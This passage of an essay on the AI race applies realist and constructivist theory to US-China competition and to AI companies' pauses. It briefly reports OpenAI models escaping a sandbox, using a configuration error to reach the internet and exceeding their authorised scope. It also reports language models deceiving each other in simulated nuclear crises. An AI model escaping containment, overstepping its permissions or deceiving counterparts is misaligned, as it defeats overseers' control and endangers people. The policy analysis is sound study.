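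The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, writing as criticalmaas in *No True Scotland*, defends a historical objection to determinism. He has collected cases of premodern societies that took surprising technological paths. Cahokia, a city in North America, developed a complex hierarchy without a writing system. Neolithic subsistence farmers in Britain built Silbury Hill, which is comparable to the pyramids of Giza in age and volume. If determinists reply that these were not real technological civilisations, he asks what would count as one. Defining the term by the technologies that determinists expect every advanced society to develop would make their claim true by definition.

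Maas also examines the argument from competition. Agrarian states tended to absorb the pastoral peoples around them, as a determinist would expect. But some sophisticated states fell to rivals that lacked their technology, as in the collapse at the end of the Bronze Age, and some peoples without central bureaucracies outlasted neighbouring empires. Maas warns of survivorship bias. Stone survives better than wood, and writing better than speech, so we know most about the societies that left the most durable remains, and these look more alike than past societies were.

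These cases establish variation, which is only the first step of Dafoe's mechanism. They show that many different paths were workable, at least for a while, but not that a society could stay on its own path next to a hostile neighbour with better weapons. Several of the most striking cases come from places with few such neighbours, so a determinist can accept nearly all of this evidence and say that competition was weak there. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes that the intensity of competition varies and has to show how intense the competition over AI is.

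Modern examples need the same care. Electric cars were common in American cities around 1900 and then nearly vanished for most of a century. Batteries were heavy and weak until recently, so competition may have selected the petrol engine for its performance. The case therefore doesn't prove that cultural preference explains the petrol engine's success.

Mechanize, an AI start-up that wants to automate all work, makes a much stronger claim than Dafoe's. It holds that people discover technologies rather than shape them, and that full automation is inevitable. The Cosmos Institute replies that people have steered technology before, and that Mechanize uses inevitability to excuse those who choose to speed up harmful technologies. I think the second point is right even if full automation arrives. The spread of a practice under competition is no evidence that it is good for anyone, as Hendrycks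 also insists.

### AI companies as a test

AI companies meet the conditions for selection better than great powers do. They release new models every few months, their customers can switch to competitors, employees who change jobs take methods with them, and some companies go bankrupt. If competition puts cautious actors at a disadvantage anywhere, it should do so among AI companies.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the best evidence for the claim that competition selects technologies and rules. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company known for caution had given up a promise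 that would have slowed its work, and it did so because of its rivals. Still, Anthropic was not close to being eliminated. In November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It seems to have changed its policy because it expected a pause to put it at a disadvantage, before any pause had done so.

Companies also slowed down that year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said that the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

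In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so this pause lasted eleven days at most. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

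OpenAI's pauses show that a company under competitive pressure can stop. They are weaker evidence against the claim that competition selects technologies and rules, because they were short and followed alarming failures. A company whose agents have attacked outsiders has commercial and legal reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about the long-term risks.

Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain by selection. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, though smaller research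 projects continued. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that reproduces parts of Amodei's essay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a fifth of the lead over Chinese developers that ChinaTalk estimated. Meanwhile, Freedom Bunker noted that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. So one company accepted a real disadvantage while a rival kept releasing models, and selection should operate under these conditions.

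By early December it was too soon to see the result. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' Chinese edition, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, but on the same day a broker rated the company favourably and it was added to a share index. It is also unclear how much Anthropic had slowed, since a company can delay one training run and still be moving faster than it used to. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that a group had found only weeks earlier that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

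Competition can also spread caution. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but doubts the strategy, because a company that builds frontier models to set an example also gives the others a reason to hurry. He thinks even the practices at the top of this race are woefully inadequate.

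Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September. According to *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino 2026), it called on the industry to deliberately slow capability development until safety research could catch up. Altman and Musk backed the call, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Support from rivals is evidence against a crude version of the selection argument, in which a company always treats another's restraint as a chance to get ahead. But endorsing a slowdown commits a company to little, and may even be in its financial interest. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, pointed out that each new model costs more than the last, so investors would more easily see a path to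 profit if the companies stopped racing.

The companies' next proposals suggest that they take selection seriously. Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. UA.News reported that OpenAI's researchers wanted common rules for the whole industry because careful companies would otherwise lose to rivals that ignored the risks. Amodei maintained that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. Anthropic already bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for its first 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every company that builds such models to do the same for 60 to 90 days.

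A private agreement to slow down would be risky even if all the companies wanted one, because the authorities might treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Congress could settle that question or impose the same limits on every American developer, so cautious companies will be at a disadvantage to their American rivals only as long as Congress allows it. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, who might gain any advantage the American companies gave up.

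## Realists who expect restraint

If American developers slowed down and Chinese developers gained ground, offensive realists would treat the gain itself as a danger, while defensive realists would first ask what China could do with it. Both schools assume that states live under anarchy and must protect themselves, but defensive realists think that conquest usually fails and that a state that frightens its rivals often ends up less safe. This is not a fringe position, since Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, calls Waltz the pre-eminent defensive realist.

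### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could threaten German colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, British ministers saw it as a threat to Britain. They were partly right, but they often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

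Neither side has to want a conflict for this to happen. Two governments may both prefer mutual restraint and still arm, because each fears that the other will not hold back. Officials can also overlook restraint entirely. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. The author considered what would follow if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and he recommended building.

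Jervis thought the main driver of the security dilemma is how much a state would suffer if it trusted a rival who then cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had shown its intentions, because it was an island and politically stable. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait. American officials and scientists disagreed about the hydrogen bomb for much the same reason. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

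The United States and China both resemble Britain more than Austria, since each is large, hard to invade and nuclear-armed. A defensive realist would expect each to have time to see what the other does before matching it, unless AI eliminates that time.

### Where AI falls among Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued that two conditions determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. The other is whether a state can tell a rival's offensive preparations from its defensive ones. Missiles on submarines, for example, can destroy cities in retaliation but are of little use for destroying other submarines, so each side can build more of them without threatening the other's ability to strike back. Land-based missiles can be used either to retaliate or to destroy a rival's missiles, so the rival cannot infer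 from them what their owner intends.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety behave like aggressors. | The dilemma exists, but states can often be secure without endangering one another. |
| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

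Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the top right box. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, with arms races and a rush to mobilise, but only because its leaders greatly underestimated how much their weapons favoured defence. Jervis argued that they could have lived in the doubly stable world if they had understood this.

Scholars disagree about which row AI belongs in. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting assessments. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe see little hope for traditional arms control, because civilian and military AI are so closely integrated that inspectors would need access to each state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, perhaps through watermarks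 or separate hardware. Miles Brundage proposes accounting for computing power instead. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so a country could show how it had used most of its chips' capacity, leaving only a small remainder unexplained.

If either scheme worked, governments and companies would have moved AI from the top row towards the bottom one, so which row AI falls in is partly a matter of choice. But separating military from civilian AI would not fully separate offence from defence. An army might use a system only to find flaws in its own software, and a civilian company's system might be just as good at finding flaws in somebody else's.

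The disagreement about columns comes largely from people making different comparisons. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, guesses that AGI would favour defence in conventional war once more than one state had it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would make fire against them more accurate. He also thinks commanders who suspected that an enemy had penetrated their computers would hesitate to start a complicated operation. But he accepts that a state might gain a great deal, at least for a while, if it alone could repair its own weaknesses and disable its enemy's communications.

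Those who put AI in the most dangerous category usually have this single state in mind. The offence-defence balance normally describes a technology that both sides have, whereas the argument for racing is about the interval before the second side gets it. Someone could agree with Fearon about the long run and still fear that interval. The danger depends on how long the interval lasts and how much the leader could do in that time.

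### Cooperation as self-help

Charles Glaser added Jervis's variables to structural realism in *Realists as Optimists* (1994/95), which Glaser later listed among the main statements of defensive realism. Glaser agreed with other structural realists that states must rely on themselves, but not that they will therefore compete, because cooperating with a rival can be a way of helping oneself.

He compares the risks of signing an arms control agreement with the risks of refusing. A government that signs may be cheated by its rival, while one that refuses may lose the arms race that follows, or draw level but leave both sides less secure. Anarchy does not determine which risk is greater. If defence is easy and cheating is slow or visible, the risks of the race may be worse, and a government that wants to survive should prefer the agreement.

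Glaser also argues that states should seek the ability to carry out particular military tasks, above all defending the homeland, whereas Mearsheimer argues that they should seek power and that more is nearly always better. On Glaser's view, a state that can already carry out these tasks gains little from more weapons, and becomes less secure if they alarm a rival into acting more dangerously. In Grieco's formula for relative gains, k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, would then be small, because a partner's larger gain matters little if the partner cannot use it to attack.

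Glaser thought restraint could also reveal a state's motives. A state bent on conquest would give up more by accepting limits on offensive weapons than a state that wanted only security, so accepting them is some evidence of peaceful aims. Accepting limits on AI would be weak evidence if they still let a state develop dual-use systems, since an aggressor might then give up very little.

The danger of losing control of its own AI gives a state another reason for restraint. But a state that holds back alone gains only part of the safety that mutual restraint would bring, because its rival's systems could still escape. It gains more if the rival slows down in response, and it could gain nothing if a more careless rival uses the delay to take the lead.

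### When a state cannot protect its people

Some realists drew a more radical conclusion from nuclear weapons. Herz argued in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) that people had accepted the modern state because its defended borders formed a hard shell around them. Bombers and nuclear missiles could pass over that shell, so the state could no longer provide the protection that justified it. By the 1960s Hans Morgenthau, the most influential American realist of his generation, also thought the nation-state was obsolete as a protector of its citizens and that some authority above nations would have to control nuclear weapons.

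Neither man convincingly explained how this would happen. Morgenthau had long argued that a world state could not exist without a world community to support it, and no such community existed. Herz admitted in 1968 that he had predicted the demise of the territorial state too soon.

Waltz began from the same vulnerability and reached the opposite conclusion. He thought nuclear-armed states would treat each other carefully because nuclear war would be ruinous for everyone, and that anarchy had therefore become safer. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 supports his view, but less strongly than it seems to, because even at a 1% annual risk the world would have had about a 45% chance of avoiding one for eighty years.

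Daniel Deudney revived the older argument in *Bounding Power* (2007). He held that people need protection from both the violence of anarchy and the oppression of an unchecked ruler, and that republics developed to provide it. How much restraint people need depends on how easily they can do each other serious harm. Once weapons can destroy any society on Earth, anarchy among states becomes as intolerable as anarchy within a town. Deudney wanted states to bind one another, above all through arms control, rather than form a world state, which might become a tyranny that nobody could escape.

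Deudney and Singh took up superintelligence in 2024. Deudney's framework suggests that it would combine both dangers, since rivals might lose control of it in a race, and a winner who did control it would have power that nobody else could check. On this reasoning, neither winning the race nor putting a single world authority in charge of the technology would make people safe. The argument is still structural, but it concerns what people need to be secure. Governments do not always do what their people need, so Morgenthau's problem of how to achieve that security remains.

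### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

If the United States and China can still destroy each other whatever happens in AI, being second is unpleasant but survivable, and the defensive realist case becomes much stronger. People who expect a decisive advantage deny this. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, lists what they think AGI could give its first owner:

- offensive military and cyber power that other states could not resist;
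- defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike;
- economic growth fast enough to transform the distribution of power;
- the means to manipulate a rival's political system from outside.

Fearon disputes most of this. He argues that AGI could end mutual vulnerability only by making possible either a first strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of parts would have to work together in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

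If an attacker has to destroy 200 weapons and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it will destroy all of them only about 13% of the time. Even at 99.9% for each weapon, at least one will survive about 18% of the time, and one warhead can devastate a city.

But the chances might not be independent, because a cyberattack on the system that transmits launch orders could in principle stop every weapon at once. Fearon replies that states already keep these systems largely separate from outside networks and could separate them further. He adds that such an attack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government that owned them.

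He thinks perfect defence would be even harder, since a country facing better missile defences could add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities in advance. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts this is likely and thinks nuclear weapons would be among the lesser worries if it were.

Other scholars were less confident in deterrence even before the recent advances in AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Fearon accepts that AI could make these forces still more vulnerable, and that states would respond with new weapons and postures that carry dangers of their own. The outcome would then depend on whether the attacker or the defender adapts faster.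 Building a sensor network and dispersing missiles both take factories and years of work, so a brilliant AI system would not by itself give the attacker a head start. His case seems weakest for a mostly digital attack, which might need much less construction.

Fearon also says less about losses short of conquest. He argues that no economic lead is large enough to let a state invade a nuclear-armed rival, and gives the example of the United States, which cannot safely invade the far poorer North Korea. But the Soviet Union broke up without an invasion. A state that fell far behind in AI might lose allies, markets and influence in the same way, even with its missiles intact. An early lead could also matter in a dispute over territory that one side values less than the other. Fearon suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

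Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders might not believe him. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, so a government could attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to become invulnerable. Sarah Kreps sees the years of uncertainty before AGI arrives as the main danger, and suggests that faster and more open development could shorten them. Brundage answers that speed already makes developers cut corners. Kreps's remedy also requires rivals to be open with each other during a race, when they have most reason to hide things.

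### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If a decisive advantage is possible, however, the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described might deter both sides from seeking it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The argument is that rivals have a reason to stop a state's bid for superintelligence whether or not they expect the state to keep control of the system. If it keeps control, it might gain a strategic monopoly and be able to dictate to them, and if it loses control, the system might threaten everyone. Rivals are most likely to act against a programme that lets AI systems take over AI research.

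Rivals would begin with espionage. They might then interfere secretly with training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other about these steps in advance, so that none of them mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They would also put data centres far from cities and use inspections to reassure rivals about what runs inside them.

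Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims that lead to two conclusions. The argument needs breaking down because deterrence depends on several conditions. The state making the threat has to recognise a dangerous project in time, be able to stop it, and be willing to risk retaliation. The other side has to believe all this and decide that the project is no longer worth pursuing.

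Recognizing a bid for dominance may be the hardest part. Satellites can spot large data centres but not a research advance that makes training far more efficient. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A state could miss a real bid or bomb a harmless commercial project. Spies inside the companies would help, but only until they were discovered, and a government that feared sabotage would look for them.

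Attribution is another difficulty. Secret sabotage can delay a project, for example by making a training run fail, without anyone knowing who was responsible. But it will not deter the victim from trying again unless the victim knows that it was attacked and why. If the attacker reveals its role, the victim may feel obliged to retaliate.

Mueller also doubts that China would want to attack. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then steal or copy the results and put them to use more effectively. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private laboratory. Such restraint would be sensible for a government that did not expect a short lead to be decisive, but a government that did might attack even with poor odds, particularly since some forms of sabotage are cheap.

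Brundage can imagine states threatening force as a last resort against a country that severely violated agreed safety and security standards. This would make such threats somewhat safer because everyone would know the rules beforehand, whereas pre-emptive attacks result partly from a lack of rules. But it requires an agreement, which the threat of sabotage was supposed to make less necessary.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. This strategy is almost the reverse of mutual vulnerability, and it aims neither to win the race nor to slow it.

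The two strategies conflict over data centres. Deterrence by sabotage works only while data centres remain vulnerable, so moving them underground would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Jervis described the same effect with nuclear weapons, where defending one side's cities could threaten the other side's deterrent. If a lead in AI is not decisive, protecting data centres is a reasonable precaution that removes a temptation to attack, but if the lead is decisive, the same protection could convince a rival that it has to attack soon.

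### If intentions change

Restraint also has to outlast the leaders who agree to it. Jervis noted that leaders who are content with the present order cannot bind their successors. Offensive realists put more weight on this than he did. An American president who accepted a limit on AI might be right that Xi Jinping would honour it, and still give an advantage to a later Chinese leader who would not.

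Mearsheimer goes further and doubts that states can meaningfully signal their intentions. He also does not think the offence-defence balance is a useful concept. But in his 2011 review of a later book by Glaser, he set these doubts aside and raised a practical objection. Defensive realists themselves describe a history full of reckless great powers, including Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany. The first state to follow Glaser's advice would have to live among such powers, and its allies might not help it in time. Mearsheimer concludes that the state should try to be much stronger than the others and sometimes consider preventive war.

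This is a good reason not to disarm alone in front of a reckless rival, but a less convincing reason to race. Mearsheimer admits that a state which arms against reckless neighbours may make them more aggressive, because the security dilemma still operates. Superior strength can discourage a rival from attacking, but it cannot stop the rival from losing control of its own AI system, and a reckless rival that fears defeat may take fewer precautions.

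How much a state would be harmed by a change in its rival's intentions depends on how quickly it can reverse its own restraint. If the United States paused training but kept its chips and engineers, it could resume within weeks of seeing China break an agreement, but it might need years if it had dismantled its data centres. A defensive realist can therefore recommend a pause and reject dismantling, provided that the state would detect cheating in time.

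The worry about future leaders also applies to the winner of a race, whose successors would inherit superintelligence. Fearon similarly sees little sense in racing to acquire the most extreme powers that people attribute to AGI, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers.

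## The constructivist case that the race is made by beliefs

Britain has enough nuclear missiles on its submarines to destroy the largest American cities, yet American governments do not arm against it. Both kinds of realist explain fear mostly by what a rival could do and how quickly. Constructivists ask why Americans see China as a rival and Britain as a friend. If the answer is what governments believe about one another, those beliefs may also explain much of the AI race, and a change in them might slow it.

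### Two strangers

Wendt accepted that the world is anarchic and that states today mostly look after themselves, but he denied that the second fact follows from the first. We cannot predict from Waltz's definition of structure whether two states will be friends or enemies, or whether they will respect each other's borders. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are weak neighbours of the United States. Wendt argued that to predict how states will behave under anarchy, we also have to know how they see themselves and each other.

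Wendt asked his readers to imagine two actors, ego and alter, who meet for the first time. Both want to survive and can do some harm, but neither wants conquest. A realist would advise each to assume the worst, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replied that society would be impossible if people always did this, because the worst is always possible. People act on what is probable, and the two strangers cannot judge that until one of them does something.

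Ego makes a gesture, such as advancing, retreating, brandishing a weapon or laying one down. Alter has to guess what the gesture means, partly from how it looks and partly from what alter would mean by it. Alter then responds, and each side now has some expectation of the other, which may be mistaken. Over many rounds these expectations harden. If each has felt threatened, each comes to think of itself as a state that must fend for itself, and the two end up in the security dilemma that realists take as their starting point. If they have reassured each other, they may come to treat each other's safety as part of their own.

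Wendt thought people would judge visitors from space by how they first behaved. If a thousand ships arrived and destroyed New York, people would know they had an enemy. If one ship arrived with what seemed to be a message of peace, they would be very alert but would probably send a reassuring answer. The example is less comforting than he intended, because visitors who could travel between stars would alarm many people whatever they said. People would fear what the visitors could do if they changed their minds. People who fear a rival's superintelligence reason in much the same way.

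Wendt also took seriously the objection that a single aggressive state can force all the others to compete. He answered that where there are many states, those that already trust one another can unite against the aggressor, but where there are only two, the second must look after itself or suffer the consequences. The contest over the most advanced AI has two leading states, so it is close to the case in which his theory leaves the least room for trust.

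### Enemies, rivals and friends

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt described three "cultures of anarchy". In a Hobbesian culture, states treat each other as enemies and recognise no limit on what they may do to one another. In a Lockean culture, they are rivals who compete and sometimes fight but accept each other's right to exist. In a Kantian culture, they are friends who settle disputes without war and defend one another. All three are forms of anarchy, so anarchy alone cannot explain which culture states live in.

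By these definitions the United States and China are rivals. They recognise each other as sovereign states, keep embassies in each other's capitals and trade heavily. But the claim that coming second in AI would be fatal assumes a Hobbesian relationship, in which the winner would use its advantage without limit. An American official who expected China to remain a Lockean rival even if it took the lead would have much less reason to hurry.

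Wendt's best-known example comes from *Constructing International Politics* (1995), a reply to Mearsheimer. Wendt wrote that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. He shared all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions, including that states are rational and cannot be certain of each other's intentions. But he denied that these assumptions lead to power politics without a further assumption about how states regard each other.

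Realists can reply that the friendship between the United States and Britain has material causes. Around 1930 American officers still had a plan for war with the British Empire. Since then the two countries have faced Germany and the Soviet Union together, and Britain has come to rely on American-made missiles. This history supports Wendt's view that hostility between two states is not permanent, but it also fits the realist view that states become friends when they share an enemy.

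AI has its own test case in the Fifth Generation project, which Japan's government launched in 1982 to build computers suited to artificial intelligence. Although Japan was an American ally and hosted American troops, American experts warned that it would take the lead, and the Pentagon's research agency responded with a programme on which it spent about $1 billion over ten years. Friendship did not prevent a race, but it meant that Americans feared losing markets rather than a war, which made the race much less dangerous.

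The comparison with British weapons also fails because a laboratory could lose control of a superintelligence, whereas British officers control where their missiles go. A superintelligence that escaped from a British laboratory would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Even if friendship with Britain means Americans don't fear how its government would use AI, they would still have reason to fear what the AI might do by itself.

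### How a technology becomes a security threat

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why governments treat some problems as matters of survival and leave others to ordinary politics. Someone has to claim that the issue endangers the nation, whether or not it does, and securitisation succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim.

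Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applied this idea to American AI companies. She wrote that they first presented AI as a project for the good of humanity, but over about two years increasingly described it as a contest between nations. By 2024 Altman was warning in the Washington Post of what China would do if it took the lead, and calling for huge investment in AI infrastructure. Werner noticed that his "us" seemed to mean both the United States and Altman himself. She agreed that AI was too powerful to let a rival have the advantage, but objected to the rhetoric because it made a dangerous contest more likely.

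People who accept that AI is a security matter can still disagree about which parts of it are threats. Aschenbrenner called his outlook "AGI realism". Its critics answer that governments could treat particular capabilities and practices, rather than all progress in AI, as threats. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, much of the American reaction concerned the company's nationality. Politicians could instead have asked whether any company, from any country, should let the public download and modify its most powerful models. A rule about that would have favoured neither country, so it might have been easier to agree on.

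The argument in Washington in September 2026 was partly about what to securitise. Amodei presented the technology as the danger, while Trump and Johnson presented the rival as the danger. Both positions call for unusual measures from government or industry, but the measures are nearly opposite.

### Who built the story of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing yet. It could crowd out careful discussion of how to develop AI and start the race it described. They distinguished these risks from those of an actual race, and from the risk that the winner would gain too much power.

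In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh made the stronger claim that American actors had largely built the story of a race to superintelligence with China, and that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to win such a race. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he wrote that the strong version of this story assumes, among other things, that AI can speed up AI research and that a leader could then keep its lead indefinitely. He still thought it plausible that AI would at some point reach that stage.

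The public record supports him that much of the talk of a race has come from Americans. The congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. In January 2025, Amodei argued that companies in democracies must have better models than Chinese companies, an argument Amadori and colleagues also quote. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite an August 2026 statement by Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, supporting measures that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. They conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

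But public statements do not show every government's aims equally well. American executives and politicians argue about strategy in newspapers, while Chinese officials rarely do. If China had a secret programme, its leaders would have good reason not to mention it, so their silence is only weak evidence that none exists.

Russian and Chinese leaders also talked this way. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and the same year China's government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. The timing of US policy also makes it harder to blame the AI companies. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before executives regularly warned about a race to superintelligence. The companies probably strengthened a fear that officials already had.

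### How a belief can make itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton called a belief a self-fulfilling prophecy if it is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is about to fail and all withdraw their money.

Werner describes a loop of this kind between the United States and China:

1. American companies and politicians claim that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else.
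2. The American government acts on the claim, for example by restricting exports of chips.
3. Chinese leaders see the restrictions as an attempt to hold their country back, and put more money into making chips at home.
4. Americans take the Chinese effort as proof that China was racing all along, and call for stronger measures.

As in the security dilemma, this loop can lead to conflict even if nobody wants one. Werner adds that Chinese leaders who accepted the American claim but doubted they could catch up might try to stop everyone's progress instead, for example by disrupting chip production in Taiwan.

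Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than a few dozen, fewer than the United States. The United States kept building anyway, until it had more than a thousand. The Soviet Union then built even faster, and by about 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. The gap Kennedy had warned of now existed, although American building was only one reason. The Soviet leaders had also been humiliated in the Cuban missile crisis, and they might have wanted a large force in any case.

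The same doubt applies to AI. If China would have invested as heavily without any American restrictions, the prophecy was correct but not self-fulfilling. One test is whether Chinese plans changed after particular American statements or measures, and by more than the progress of the technology would explain. An effect is easiest to show for spending on chips, because export restrictions give a country an obvious reason to produce its own. It is harder to show that rhetoric alone changed anything.

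The Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that the race story's accuracy matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the essays, accepts that nations will compete over AI but thinks that calling the competition an arms race encourages nationalism and discourages collaboration. Quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she argues that AI has no finish line, so leaders who believe in one can follow only one rule, which is never to slow down or help anyone else speed up.

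Harding is right only if followers can always catch up, because a permanent lead would be much like a finish line, whatever people called it. Another contributor, the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro, warns from Japan's experience that countries lose influence if they grow complacent about technological change. His warning is compatible with her argument, but it is a reminder that falling behind harms countries even when nobody is talking about a race.

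### Simulated crises between language models

Researchers can use AI systems to approximate rerunning a crisis with different beliefs, which governments cannot do with a real one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

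On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention, and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and notified only that model.

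The models often deceived each other, and threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. When both sides' threats were credible, conflicts sped up. No model gave way or withdrew, although some sometimes reduced the level of violence. The nuclear taboo, the shared sense that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable, did not restrain them, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Deadlines also greatly affected which models won. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%.

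These games are weak evidence about states, though a constructivist might welcome the last result, because belief in a deadline resembles belief in a finish line and seems to have changed how the models played. The models learned from human writing, including a great deal of nuclear strategy and many stories about war, so they may be imitating what people write about crises rather than what leaders do in them. They had no cities to lose, and no voters, generals or allies to answer to. The game also made them adversaries from the start and ended with a winner, so it could not show how two states become enemies.

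Payne says that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models in a simulated US-China crisis were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The results matter more directly if governments begin to ask such models for advice, since officials might then get more aggressive advice than most human advisers would give.

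### Whether gestures can be trusted

The most damaging realist reply is that ego's friendly gesture may not prove friendly intent, since a state that planned to attack later would also want to appear friendly now. Chinese leaders, for example, might make the same speech about a joint AI slowdown whether they meant to honour it or exploit it.

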